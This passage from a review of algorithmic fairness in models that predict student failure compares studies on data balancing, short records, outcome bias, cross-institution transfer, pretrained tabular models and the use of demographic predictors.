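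The gap between women and men changed direction from one university to the other. At the first, women failed less often than men, and the model had lower recall and fewer false alarms for women. At the second, about 24% of women and 19% of men failed, and the model had higher recall and more false alarms for women. At both universities, the gaps for women and URM students were in the direction expected from their failure rates, whether the group was large or small.

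This is still a comparison of two universities, not an experiment. The second model's training data included only about 93 failing students, and the model was weak, with a kappa of 0.21. The recall gap for URM students has a margin of error of about 20 points. The second university also supplied only seven predictors, compared with fourteen at the first. Its data lacked the share of attempted credits completed and readiness for calculus.

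Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the missing predictors by rebuilding the first university's model with a similarly short list. Recall fell from 43% to 36%, almost the same as the 37% at the second university, so the shorter list probably explains why the second model was weaker overall. They did not publish the rebuilt model's scores for each group, which would have been the best comparison with the diverse campus.

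### Giving Black students half of the training data in Virginia

Bird and colleagues randomly dropped non-Black students from the Virginia community colleges' training data until Black students made up half of it. In a separate test, they fitted one model to Black students and another to White students. The table gives the AUC for each approach.

| Model and training data | White students | Black students | Gap |
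|---|---|---|---|
| Course completion, everyone | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.024 |
| Course completion, half Black | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.021 |
| Course completion, separate models | 0.802 | 0.778 | 0.024 |
| Degree completion, everyone | 0.893 | 0.880 | 0.013 |
| Degree completion, half Black | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.012 |
| Degree completion, separate models | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.014 |

Over-representing Black students raised their AUC for course completion by about 0.001, less than its standard error. The gap narrowed slightly, mainly because AUC fell for White students. The course model still overestimated Black students' chances of completion by about as much as before, and the degree model's calibration worsened among the students with the highest predicted risk. Copying Black students' records or giving them extra weight produced very similar results.

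Training a separate model for each race improved calibration for course completion but worsened it for degree completion at most cut-offs. Bird and colleagues attribute the worse calibration for degree completion to how they selected students. With separate models, the lowest 10% of scores is taken within each race, so it contains exactly 10% of Black students. In the shared degree model, considerably more than 10% of Black students were in the lowest 10% of scores. Taking the same share of each race therefore leaves out Black students at high risk, even if the risk scores are no worse.

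The separate models also show why the mix made so little difference. Eight of the ten most important predictors of course completion were the same for Black and White students, as were nine of the ten for degree completion. Some predictors ranked differently, such as age, which was second for White students and tenth for Black students in the course model. But if records relate to results in much the same way in both groups, a model can learn most of those relationships from either group.

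The training data had 4.4 million course enrolments, so it always included many Black students, even though they were a minority. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a low share does little harm when a group has plenty of examples, but it cannot show what happens to a group with only 31 failures.

### Changing the racial mix without changing the size

The best-controlled experiment uses data from American schools. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) predicted whether students would be in the top or bottom half in ninth-grade mathematics. They used two datasets, one of about 20,000 students from 940 high schools and one of about 3,000 students from ten private middle schools. They compared White and Asian students with Black, Hispanic and Native American students. They treated the top half as the positive outcome, so the figures below are converted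 to treat the bottom half as "failing".

| | High school: White and Asian | High school: Black, Hispanic and Native American | Middle school: White and Asian | Middle school: Black, Hispanic and Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the bottom half | 43% | 62% | 48% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Recall | 70% | 82% | 68% | 72% |
| False-alarm rate | 21% | 37% | 21% | 28% |

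In the high school data, the random forest was equally accurate for both groups but made different errors. It wrongly predicted a bottom-half result for 37% of the Black, Hispanic and Native American students who finished in the top half, compared with 21% of the White and Asian students. If a school used these predictions to assign students to basic or advanced mathematics, it would place a larger share of capable Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the basic course. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would miss a larger share of struggling White and Asian students.

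Jeong and colleagues then trained new forests on the same total number of students each time, varying the share who were Black, Hispanic or Native American from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Accuracy for each group changed by no more than 5 points. As the share rose, accuracy increased slightly for these students and decreased slightly for White and Asian students, as the hypothesis predicts.

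Recall and the false-alarm rate changed much more. In the high school data, recall rose from about 60% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from about 20% to 50% as the mix went from one extreme to the other. Each rate moved in the same direction for both groups, and the gaps between the groups remained at every mix.

The researchers explain this by the failure rate in the training data. More Black, Hispanic and Native American students meant more students in the bottom half, so the forest predicted that result more readily for everybody. When they plotted a ROC curve for each of the eleven mixes, the curves almost coincided, and only the position of the default threshold on the curve had moved. Changing the mix was therefore much like changing the threshold. (They drew one curve per mix, not one per group, so a small change in how well the model ranked one group might not be visible.)

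This also helps explain why dropping men had so little effect in the physics course. Men and women have similar failure rates in that course, so training on equal numbers of each lowers the share of training students with a C, D or F only from 37% to about 35%. In the high school data, replacing one group with the other raises the failure rate from 43% to 62%.

The gap in errors was smallest when the training data contained only White and Asian students. Jeong and colleagues point out that this mix also produced the fewest false alarms for both groups, which makes it attractive for placing students in advanced classes. But a college should be careful about copying it, because this model flagged the fewest students and missed about 40% of those who finished in the bottom half. A model that flags hardly anyone has small gaps whatever its training data, and a school can flag fewer students by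 raising the threshold, without removing anyone from the training data.

Jeong and colleagues doubt that different failure rates explain the original gap, because a gap persisted when they removed that difference. They dropped low-performing Black, Hispanic and Native American students until both groups had the same share in the top half, which narrowed the false-alarm gap from 16 to 11 points. But the minority students who remained were more successful than their records would suggest, and the model could not learn this because it had no race variable. It would have overestimated their risk even if the original model had been sound.

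However, a calculation like the one for the physics groups suggests that different failure rates could account for the whole gap. If we start from the error rates for White and Asian high school students and change only the failure rate, from 43% to 62%, the bell-curve assumptions give a recall of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 41%. Both are higher than the 82% and 37% that the researchers observed for the other group.

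Removing predictors narrowed the gaps too. When Jeong and colleagues dropped the five variables that best predicted a student's race, including first language, family income and a parent's education, the false-alarm gap fell to 11 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing all the parental and socioeconomic variables reduced the gap to 9 points but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The choice of predictors affected the gap more than the racial mix did.

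### Studies in which balancing helped

The other studies of balancing disagree. Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Fairness of Course Success Prediction Models*, trained four kinds of model to predict success in three information technology courses at an Australian university, and none was consistently fair in all three. They then retrained the models on three types of balanced data and found that balancing the groups and the outcomes could be a first step but was not enough to make the models fair. They warn that a college that blames imbalance without checking may balance its data without fixing the real cause.

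In a 2025 study of high school statistics students, Cheng and colleagues also found that balancing did not always reduce bias. The test data included only about six students who were neither White nor Asian, so this finding is weak evidence on its own.

The most favourable results come from Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias*. They used eleven techniques to balance the numbers of women and men in three datasets. Some techniques removed students from the larger group, and others created artificial students for the smaller group by blending the records of similar real ones. Most of the techniques reduced the gap in at least two of the datasets.

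One technique, called Tomek links, looks for pairs of very similar records from the two groups and removes the one from the larger group. It produced these results, where ABROCA is the area between the ROC curves for women and men:

| Task | Women in the data | ABROCA before | ABROCA after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting dropout from online courses in China | 31% | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
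| Predicting who passes at the Open University | 45% | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Identifying forum posts about course content | 60% | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.842 | 0.831 |

Balancing shrank the gap between women and men by about 40% in both sets of student outcomes. Accuracy fell little or not at all, so balancing is a remedy with little downside if the result is reliable. Sha and colleagues also report that adding records to the smaller group can improve predictions for that group without harming those for the larger group.

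But the results don't show that a shortage of women caused the gaps. The Open University data were already nearly balanced, yet the original gap there was as large as in the dropout data, where women were much scarcer, and it shrank by at least as much. The techniques also choose which students to remove or imitate, and Sha and colleagues left out simple random sampling, which would have isolated the effect of balance. Training size varied too, because some techniques removed records and others added them.

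Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. The published scores have no margins of error, and two of the eleven techniques widened the dropout gap, by 14% and 17%. The forum task's test data had only about 740 posts, so few that chance alone could produce an ABROCA of about 0.03. A change from 0.068 to 0.060 is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

Sha and colleagues found that gaps tended to occur when one group was harder to predict than the other. They measured this difficulty by counting how many of each student's five most similar classmates had a different outcome. A group whose members often have different outcomes from their closest matches is harder to predict, even if it is as large as the other group.

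Jiang and Pardos (2021), in *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction*, also improved university grade predictions for historically underserved groups through sampling. They sampled racial groups in inverse proportion to their past results, so that groups with lower grades got more weight. This is evidence that the training mix can matter, but the weights depended on a group's grades rather than its size. When Jiang and Pardos aimed for equal performance across races instead, they got the fairest results by balancing the grades in the training data and using a training method designed to reduce racial differences.

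Sha and colleagues also cite *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) as evidence that imbalanced data lead to biased predictions. Gardner and colleagues introduced ABROCA and looked for characteristics of online courses that were associated with it. An association with gender balance is hard to interpret, because courses with few women also differ from others in subject and teaching, and chance alone raises ABROCA when one group is small. Gardner and colleagues found no strict trade-off between performance and fairness, so a college need not assume that a fairer model will predict less well.

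### Comparing the evidence

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a low share of the training data is the main cause of the gaps in the physics course. They provide much less evidence about whether having very few students in a group causes them. Nobody has trained the physics model with substantially more failing URM students, which would require many more years of the university's records.

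A researcher can test the effect of small numbers by shrinking a large group in the training data. For example, she could train on all the men and then on progressively smaller random samples of them, adding women to keep the total fixed, and measure how predictions for men change. If those predictions stayed about as accurate with only 31 failing men in the training data, small numbers alone would be a poor explanation for bad predictions about URM students. Small numbers could still matter if URM students' records relate to their grades in an unusual way.

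| Study | Change to the training data | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVore and colleagues | Dropped men until the groups were equal | The recall gap stayed at about 10 points | Added no women and did not fix the total size |
| DeVore and colleagues | Trained on each group alone | Recall for a C, D or F rose for women, with more false alarms. Recall for a D or F fell for URM students | No comparison with equally few majority students |
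| Yang and colleagues | Repeated the analysis at a more diverse university | Gaps of similar size remained | Only 186 failures, and half as many predictors |
| Bird and colleagues | Made Black students half of the training data | Almost no change in AUC, and no better calibration | Black students were already numerous |
| Deho and colleagues | Used three types of balanced data | Balancing was not enough to ensure fairness | Three courses in one subject at one university |
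| Jeong and colleagues | Varied the racial mix at a fixed size | Misses and false alarms traded places, and the gaps remained | ROC curves not separated by group |
| Sha and colleagues | Applied eleven balancing techniques by gender | Most reduced the gap in at least two of three tasks | No random sampling, fixed size or margins of error |
| Jiang and Pardos | Sampled groups in inverse proportion to past results | Better predictions for underserved groups | Weight depended on grades, not on group size |
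| Cheng and colleagues | Balanced a small high school dataset | Balancing did not always reduce bias | About six minority students in the test data |

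## Looking for other causes of the gaps

If neither different failure rates nor a shortage of examples explains a gap, the cause may be in the students' records, in how the college recorded their results, or in when and where the training data came from. Balancing the groups in the training data does not fix any of these problems.

### Short records

The models for Virginia's community colleges overestimated Black students' success relative to that of White students with similar scores. To find out why, Bird and colleagues separated first-term students from returning students. The miscalibration was more than twice as large for first-term students in both the course model and the degree model.

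The course model has much less data on new students. For a returning student, it can use GPA, credits earned and grades in the course's prerequisites. For a new student, it has only facts such as age, programme, course and instructor. The researchers set the missing predictors to zero and added a variable that marks the student as new.

An invented example shows how this can cause miscalibration. Suppose 1,000 new students have practically identical records. They include 300 Black students, 40% of whom fail, and 700 White students, 30% of whom fail. The model cannot distinguish between the students, so its AUC is 0.5 and it gives everyone a risk of 33%, which is 7 points too low for the Black students and 3 points too high for the White students. A term later, every student has a GPA, and the model gives higher risk scores to those with low grades. If Black and White students with the same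 GPA fail equally often, the miscalibration disappears, even though Black students still fail more often overall.

In the test data, Black students were more likely than White students to be new, with only one term on record, because fewer of them stay in college. They were 17% more likely in the course data and 25% more likely in the degree data. These are relative differences, so if 20% of White students were new, 23% to 25% of Black students would be. This difference in the mix of new and returning students can explain only a small part of the miscalibration. The larger problem is probably that new students of both races have short records.

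In most cases, using separate models for new and returning students reduced the miscalibration only modestly. This would be expected if the problem is missing data, because a separate model has no more information about a new student than a shared model does. Bird and colleagues also looked at the five most popular courses and found that the miscalibration was clearly smallest in a second English course, the only one of the five that students normally cannot take in their first term.

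Short records do not fully explain the gaps, since AUC stayed lower for Black students in all of these models. Bird and colleagues suspect that college records are less useful for predicting Black students' success. They trained a separate model on each group and measured how well it fit its own training data. AUC was 0.80 for White students and 0.78 for Black students in the course data, and 0.88 and 0.86 in the degree data.

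Their other measures of fit are harder to interpret. Efron's R², a measure of explained variation, was 0.45 for White students and 0.36 for Black students in the degree data, but it tends to be lower for rarer outcomes, and far fewer Black students finished a degree. In the course data, Efron's R² was slightly higher for Black students. McFadden's R² in the course data was 0.44 for White students and 0.23 for Black students, which is hard to reconcile with such similar AUCs. The records are probably only slightly less informative about Black students.

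An evaluator can check for this problem by computing AUC and calibration separately for students with one term on record and for those with more. If the gap is mostly among new students, high school transcripts or an intake survey may narrow it. Additional data can improve predictions. In the recent physics classes, adding homework and exam results to the registrar's data raised recall from 50% before the course to 56% in week 2 and 68% in week 8. Yang and colleagues did not publish these results by group, so it is unknown whether the gaps shrank.

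### Predictors with different meanings

The relationship between maths scores and grades can differ between groups. Women and men with equal scores may get different grades on average, or each extra point may raise the expected grade more for one group than for the other. A model that treats the score the same way for everyone will then overestimate some students' grades and underestimate others'.

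When Bird and colleagues fitted a separate course model for each race, the weight on college credits earned was more than twice as large for White students as for Black students. Such differences need careful interpretation because credits, GPA and time in college overlap, and a model can shift weight among them and still make nearly the same predictions. The different weights had little effect on AUC for either group.

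Adding race to the shared model tests whether students of different races with otherwise similar records have different results on average. In the course model, the coefficient for Black students was −0.3, which lowers the odds of success by about 26%. This would reduce a 75% chance of completing the course to 69%. Adding race also improved this model's calibration. In the degree model, the coefficient was only −0.03, which could easily be chance, and adding race made calibration slightly worse. The course coefficient suggests that the predictors lack something related to both race and results, but it does not show what.

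Physics courses offer a clearer case of a missing predictor. In Salehi, Burkholder and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of incoming preparation and demographics on performance in Physics I*, the outcome was the final exam score at three US universities. The table shows how far each group's average was below that of other students, in standard deviations, with the range across the universities:

| Group | No adjustment | Same maths SAT or ACT score | Same maths score and physics pretest score |
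|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.24–0.28 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.02–0.04 |
| URM students | 0.16–0.51 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.02–0.16 |
| First-generation students | 0.24–0.53 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.11–0.12 |

A model that used only maths scores would have overestimated women's exam results at all three universities. Women and men had similar maths scores but different preparation in physics, which the pretest measured. For underrepresented minority students, accounting for maths scores alone removed most of the gap.

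Course grades can show the opposite pattern. In the 7,184 physics records that Yang and colleagues used, women and men had the same average maths percentile (79), but women's average physics grade was higher (2.83 versus 2.67). A model based on maths scores alone would have underestimated women's grades. Women also had higher high school and college GPAs, so adding GPAs to the model would have corrected at least part of the error.

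The direction varies even among studies of grades. *Mediational effect of prior preparation on performance differences of students* (Stewart, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an earlier study by Hazari and colleagues at several universities, in which women, Latino students and African American students got lower physics grades than White men with similar maths scores and high school maths preparation. A college therefore has to measure the direction in its own data.

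One way to look for other causes of the gaps is to fit a regression that predicts the course grade from the maths score, the group, and the product of the two. The group term measures the average grade difference between students with the same score. The product term measures whether an extra point on the maths score is associated with a larger grade difference in one group than in another. Stewart and colleagues found significant product terms in their data on 4,490 students. Using the full range of grades, not just pass or fail, helps when a group has few failures. The evaluator should then check that adding the extra terms improves predictions for new students, because a small group can easily produce a large product term by chance.

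### Skewed outcomes

All the scores in a fairness test compare predictions with recorded results, so the test cannot be used to tell whether those results are themselves unfair to one group.

Suppose 20% of students in each of two groups have not learned the material. Graders fail all of these students, but in the second group they also fail 5% of the students who have learned it. The recorded failure rates are then 20% and 24%. A model that matched the record perfectly would have a recall, precision and AUC of 100% in both groups, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated. It would still wrongly flag four in every 100 students in the second group. An evaluator who saw that the model flagged this group more often would attribute the difference to the group's higher recorded failure rate.

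Bird and colleagues cite a commercial health care algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used spending to measure how ill patients were, even though less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Bird and colleagues argue that their data avoid this problem by recording the actual outcome rather than a substitute.

A grade is partly a judgment, and the researchers' rules determine what counts as failure. Their course model treats a withdrawal as a failure, even if the student left to take a job. Their degree model counts only awards from Virginia's community colleges, so a student who transfers early and graduates from a university elsewhere counts as a failure. If one group withdraws or transfers more often for reasons unrelated to coursework, the model will learn to predict higher risk for its members.

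Bird and colleagues tested whether course placement distorted the outcomes. Black and White students choose somewhat different courses and programmes, which may differ in difficulty. If this had caused the miscalibration, fitting a separate model for each of the five most popular courses and programmes should have reduced it. Instead, the miscalibration was slightly larger in most of the courses, and it nearly disappeared in only one programme, an associate degree in science. Placement is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the test cannot detect unfair grading within a course, because the separate models were trained on the same grades.

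The choice of outcome can also determine whether there is a gap. Salehi and colleagues had course grades but used exam scores because grading standards varied greatly between the three universities. Stewart and colleagues found no significant difference between women's and men's course grades, but they found a significant gap on a physics concepts test at the end of the course. Differences in maths scores and earlier physics knowledge explained 40% of that gap. Some researchers suspect that such tests are biased, so the test may not be the fairer measure.

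Automated grading is another possible source of skewed outcomes. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had GPT-4o score students' essays and guess whether the writers were native speakers. On some sets of essays, GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. If a college included such scores in course grades, a classifier trained on the grades would reproduce those errors.

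To check the outcome, a college needs a second measure without the same fault, such as a common exam that instructors grade without seeing students' names. If one group fails the course more often than other students with the same exam score, the college should examine how instructors grade homework and how it records withdrawals. Results in the next course can also help, but they exist only for students who took it.

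### Training data from other years

Teaching changes over time, so a model trained on old records may not fit the current course. For example, if a course replaced lectures with small-group tutorials, and the tutorials helped first-generation students more than others, a model trained mostly on the lecture years would overestimate these students' risk.

Yang and colleagues used the same registrar's variables for the recent students, whose teaching was stable, as for the full sample, but got better results from far fewer students:

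| Students | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,184 from 2000–2018 | 43% | 44% | 0.36 |
| 1,683 from 2016–2019 | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |

Yang and colleagues recommend training on years when the course had the same format as it will have when the model is used. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The recent test data included only about 84 failing students, so the 95% interval for the 7-point gain in recall runs from about −5 to +19. The two models also made predictions for different students, and the recent students may have been easier to predict. A better comparison would test both models on the same recent class. Yang and colleagues did not publish scores by group for the recent students, so it is unclear whether stable teaching narrowed any gap.

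Both physics papers also split the students at random, which puts every year in both the training and the test data. This split cannot show how well a model works on later students. Bird and colleagues instead trained on earlier students and tested on later ones, which matches how a college would use the model.

### Models from another institution

A small college may not have enough records to train its own model. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it could use one trained elsewhere. Four US public universities each trained a model to predict which first-year students would leave before the next autumn. They then exchanged the models, because privacy rules made it hard to share student records.

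The table shows how AUC changed when a university replaced its own model with one from another university, or with the average prediction of all three outside models. The last two columns give the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups: URM women, URM men, other women and other men.

| University | Students who left | Change in AUC, one outside model | Change in AUC, average of three | Group gap, own model | Group gap, average of three |
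|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| B | 43% | −0.04 to 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| C | 6% | −0.09 to −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| D | 2% | −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Three of the twelve single transfers performed significantly worse than the university's own model, one at A and two at C. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the average of three outside models performs about as well as a local model. That may be too optimistic for university C, where the interval for the change runs from −0.11 to +0.01. The margins of error at B and D are about 0.12 or more either way, so a substantial loss is also possible there.

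The group gaps mostly stayed about the same whichever university the model came from. At university A, where 40% of students were URM, the gap was 0.14 both with A's own model and with the model from D, where only 14% of students were URM. This is further evidence that the mix of students in the training data did not cause the gaps. Women who were not URM were the worst-ranked group in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and university. But the gaps at B and D are very uncertain, and all the gaps look larger than they are because each is the difference between the best and worst of four groups.

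At university B, 43% of students left, compared with only 2% at university D. A model trained at B could therefore have a high AUC at D and still give students there risk scores that are far too high. A college that uses a model trained elsewhere has to recalibrate the scores, choose its own threshold, and compare recall and false alarms between groups of its own students.

Other studies of transfer have had mixed results. Gardner and colleagues report that Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014) applied an early warning model from a liberal arts college at four other institutions, where recall fell from 85% to between 61% and 84%. Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014) studied models that infer students' emotional states from their use of tutoring software. These models did not work well when trained on one student population and tested on another, especially when the second was rural.

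Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) had much less difficulty with a similar task, using data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. Models trained on one group of students worked about as well on the others, and separate models for each group were only slightly better than a single model for everyone. Models can therefore transfer well between groups, at least when the students use the same platform.

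### Pretrained models

Some newer models learn general patterns before a college uses them. TabPFN, one of the best known, was trained on millions of artificial data tables. A college gives it the records and results of past students as examples, and it predicts current students' results without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer version, released in May of that year.

The college can choose the examples but not the data used in pretraining. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) notes that these models do not let a user give some records more weight than others, so a college that wants to balance women and men has to leave some men out of the examples. In the paper's tests on eight datasets, choosing examples whose group was hard to guess from the other variables was more effective than balancing the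 groups.

Pretraining doesn't make predictions fair by itself. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested TabPFN on US law school records. They removed 70% of the minority students with high admission test scores, then trained each model on 500 of the remaining students. For comparison, they also trained each model on 500 students from the full data.

| Model | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, after removal | Gap in error rates, full data | Gap in error rates, after removal |
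|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 90% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | 91% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The gaps are averages for race and sex. Liu and colleagues write that TabPFN had the smallest gap on these data, but the random forest's gap is smaller in their figures. Removing the students narrowed the gap for every model, though one would expect it to widen if missing students were the cause. In income data, a similar removal widened the gap for every model. These results come from only 500 training records and five repetitions, with no published margins of error. They are therefore weak evidence about any one cause, but they are no reason for a college to skip the fairness test.

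*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into pretraining and reports consistent improvements on 132 tasks. The method discourages the model from using information that reveals a student's group. If it succeeded completely, every group would get the same distribution of risk scores, even if their failure rates differed.

A language model can predict a student's result without any examples from the college. It can also process teachers' comments and student essays, as *Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* (2025) describes. Comments could add information about students with short records, but they also bring teachers' judgments into the prediction.

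A language model's learned associations can be hard to predict. In the counselling audit by Adamczyk and colleagues, nearly every demographic label raised the ratings compared with "a student" when the description was negative but gave no grades or other figures. An evaluator can look for such effects by running the same record with different demographic labels.

The model's predictions still have to be compared with real results. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that features of the risk scores, such as how widely they vary, partly indicate how well a language model will do on a task. The paper warns against relying on these features instead of testing the model on known outcomes. Such a test does not require access to the model. Bird and colleagues note that a college can repeat most of their analysis with only the risk scores and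 the students' results, and they suggest asking vendors for the raw scores.

### From symptom to cause

More than one row of this table may apply to the same model.

| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The group that fails more often has higher recall and more false alarms | Different failure rates | Compare failure rates among students with the same risk score |
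| Predictions are worse for a very small group whose records relate differently to results | Too few examples | Add new students from the group while keeping the total fixed |
| Miscalibration or low AUC mainly among new students | Short records | Compare students with equally long records, then add high school or survey data |
| Students with the same risk score fail at different rates, even with equally long records | A predictor with a different meaning, or a missing predictor | Add the group and its product with each main predictor, then test on new students |
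| Nothing unusual in any score, but instructors or departments grade differently | Skewed outcomes | Compare grades with an exam graded without names |
| Good results on a random split but worse results for the latest class | Changes in teaching or students | Train on earlier years and test on the latest one |
| A borrowed model ranks students well but flags far too many or too few | Different failure rates at the two institutions | Recalibrate on local students and compare the groups again |
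| A prediction changes when only the group label changes | Associations from pretraining | Run the same records under different labels, then compare the scores with real results |

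## Correcting the gaps and deciding whether to use the model

Which remedy is worth trying depends largely on what causes the gap, because most remedies address one kind of fault and do little for the others.

| Cause | Remedy | Measured effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples from the group | Add new students from the group | Nobody has tested this in the physics course | Can take decades, or bring in records from different courses |
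| Short records or a missing predictor | Add homework, a pretest or high school data | Recall in recent physics classes rose from 50% before the course to 68% in week 8 | Late predictions leave less time to help |
| Same score, different risk in each group | Add group membership as a predictor | Better calibration in Virginia's course model, slightly worse in its degree model | Treats students differently because of their group |
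| Records relate to results differently in each group | Train a separate model for each group | In physics, the clearest gain was in a large group | Small groups lose the benefit of everyone else's records |
| Low weight of the group in training | Reweight or balance the training data | Little effect in Virginia and in national data | Can reduce the weight of the students who most need to be found |
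| Different failure rates | None for the model itself, though separate thresholds can equalize an error rate | Equal false-alarm rates in one university's course-grade data | Moves flags to students at lower risk |

### More students and better predictors

Collecting data on more students is the obvious way to fix a shortage of examples, but it can take decades when the group is small. At its past rate, the physics department would need another 40 years to have 100 URM students with a D or F in the training half.

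Adding a predictor can help within a semester. For example, including a physics pretest makes a student's gender much less useful to the model, because the pretest accounted for nearly all of the exam gap between women and men in Salehi and colleagues' study. The evaluator still has to recompute the model's scores for every group after adding a predictor, since the gaps may remain.

A separate model is worth trying only for a large group, because the physics model trained only on underrepresented minority students did worse than the shared model.

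### Gender, race and family background as predictors

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use a student's gender, race or first-generation status. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) ran the largest direct test in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* They used the first-term records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a US public university to predict who would not return the next autumn. They trained each model once with and once without gender, underrepresented minority (URM) status, first-generation status and high financial need. They then tested the models on students who entered in autumn 2018, after all the students in the training data.

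For residential students, adding the four variables left accuracy at 83.9%, recall at 54.1% and specificity at 89.1%. For online students, each score rose by 0.2 percentage points or less. Differences between groups in these scores also stayed about the same, and for residential students both versions of the model had gaps on all four variables.

The order of the risk list did change a little. Residential first-generation students moved down by an average of 62 places out of 14,275, and students with a graduate parent moved up by 27. Yu and colleagues call this a slight gain in fairness because the group with the higher dropout rate (18%, compared with 14%) received relatively lower risk scores. The change helps first-generation students if a high score counts against them, but it makes them less likely to get help if advisers call students with high scores. They may have moved down because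 predictions based on their grades and other records already overestimated their risk, but the study cannot confirm this because it did not compare calibration between groups.

In Virginia, using race improved the course model's calibration but worsened the degree model's. Bird and colleagues found that the course model improved most for the students at highest risk, with no real loss of accuracy. Using race had opposite effects even though the two models came from the same team and college system and had similar predictors, so a result from another college is a poor guide to how using race will affect a new model.

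The Virginia course model's risk scores will differ between Black and White students even if race is left out, because nine of its ten strongest predictors had different averages for the two groups. Black students' GPAs were 15 to 20% lower than White students'.

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, argue for keeping demographic variables out of the model and using them only to check it. One of their reasons is that an adviser can act on poor attendance but cannot change a student's race. If the two are correlated, a model with both may shift weight from attendance to race, so the score will respond less when the student's attendance improves. A student from an advantaged group can lose out too, because the model may rate him as low-risk while he is failing his classes.

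Their other main reason is that the model can learn somebody's prejudice from the variable. They describe an early paper in which adding race improved predictions of course grades, even among students with the same assignment marks and participation. Students from a disadvantaged group were getting lower grades for apparently equal work. Warning the instructors that these students were at risk would not have solved that problem, and might have confirmed what the instructors already believed.

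Yu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that leaving the variables out can amount to a "colorblind" approach that ignores real inequality. Baker and colleagues accept that a model without race may lead staff to blame students for the effects of discrimination. They reply that a model with race can do the same, since staff may take "race" on a list of risk factors to mean that something about the group's culture causes failure. Neither paper tested which misreading is more likely, and the answer depends on the staff and what they see on the screen.

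*Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness* (Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues) compares models with and without demographic variables on four public datasets, from Colombia, Portugal, the Middle East and the UK. Demographic variables added little or nothing to a model's accuracy once it had earlier grades or study activity, but the models still used them. In the Open University data, deleting the demographic terms from a fitted model changed a third of its predictions. That figure exaggerates their influence, because the researchers did not refit the model afterward, and refitting would have made up for much of the loss.

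They recommend leaving the variables out but warn that this may not make the model fair. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest group's share of favourable predictions by the highest group's, so 1 means equal shares. Removing the variables raised the average ratio from 0.79 to 0.82 in the Open University data and from 0.42 to 0.59 in a small Middle Eastern dataset, but hardly changed it in the other two datasets. In the Portuguese data, the ratio for students with different journey times to school fell from 0.87 to 0.80. Since this measure doesn't account for who actually failed, it cannot show whether these changes made the predictions more accurate.

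Both sides agree that demographic variables seldom improve accuracy when a model already has grades. Cohausz and colleagues see this as a reason to drop the variables, while Yu and colleagues think keeping them does no harm. A college can train the model both ways and compare how often students with the same score fail in each group, especially near the threshold. If the two versions are equally well calibrated, the one without the variables is easier to defend, and advisers can act on the reasons for its predictions. If only the version with the variables is well calibrated, the college should look for the predictor missing from the other version before settling for demographic variables. Either way, it needs to keep the demographic data on file to test the model for fairness.

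### Reweighting and fairness limits during training

Reweighting makes some students count for more than one example and others for less. In the usual version, each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

(share of students in the group × share of students with the outcome) / (share of students with both).

After weighting, every group has the same failure rate in the training data. In the physics data, a woman who failed would count as 1.25 students and a URM student who failed as 0.74. The method therefore gives less weight to failing URM students, even though the model already has too few examples of them. It was designed for decisions such as hiring, where a model might reject too many people from a disadvantaged group.

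Gándara and colleagues tested reweighting and three other methods on their national data, where the outcome was a bachelor's degree:

- Disparate impact remover changes the other predictors, such as native language and family composition, until their distributions overlap and no longer reveal a student's race.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains the model many times, changing the weights each time to bring a chosen gap between groups under a limit.
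- The meta-fair classifier searches for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a set of fairness limits.

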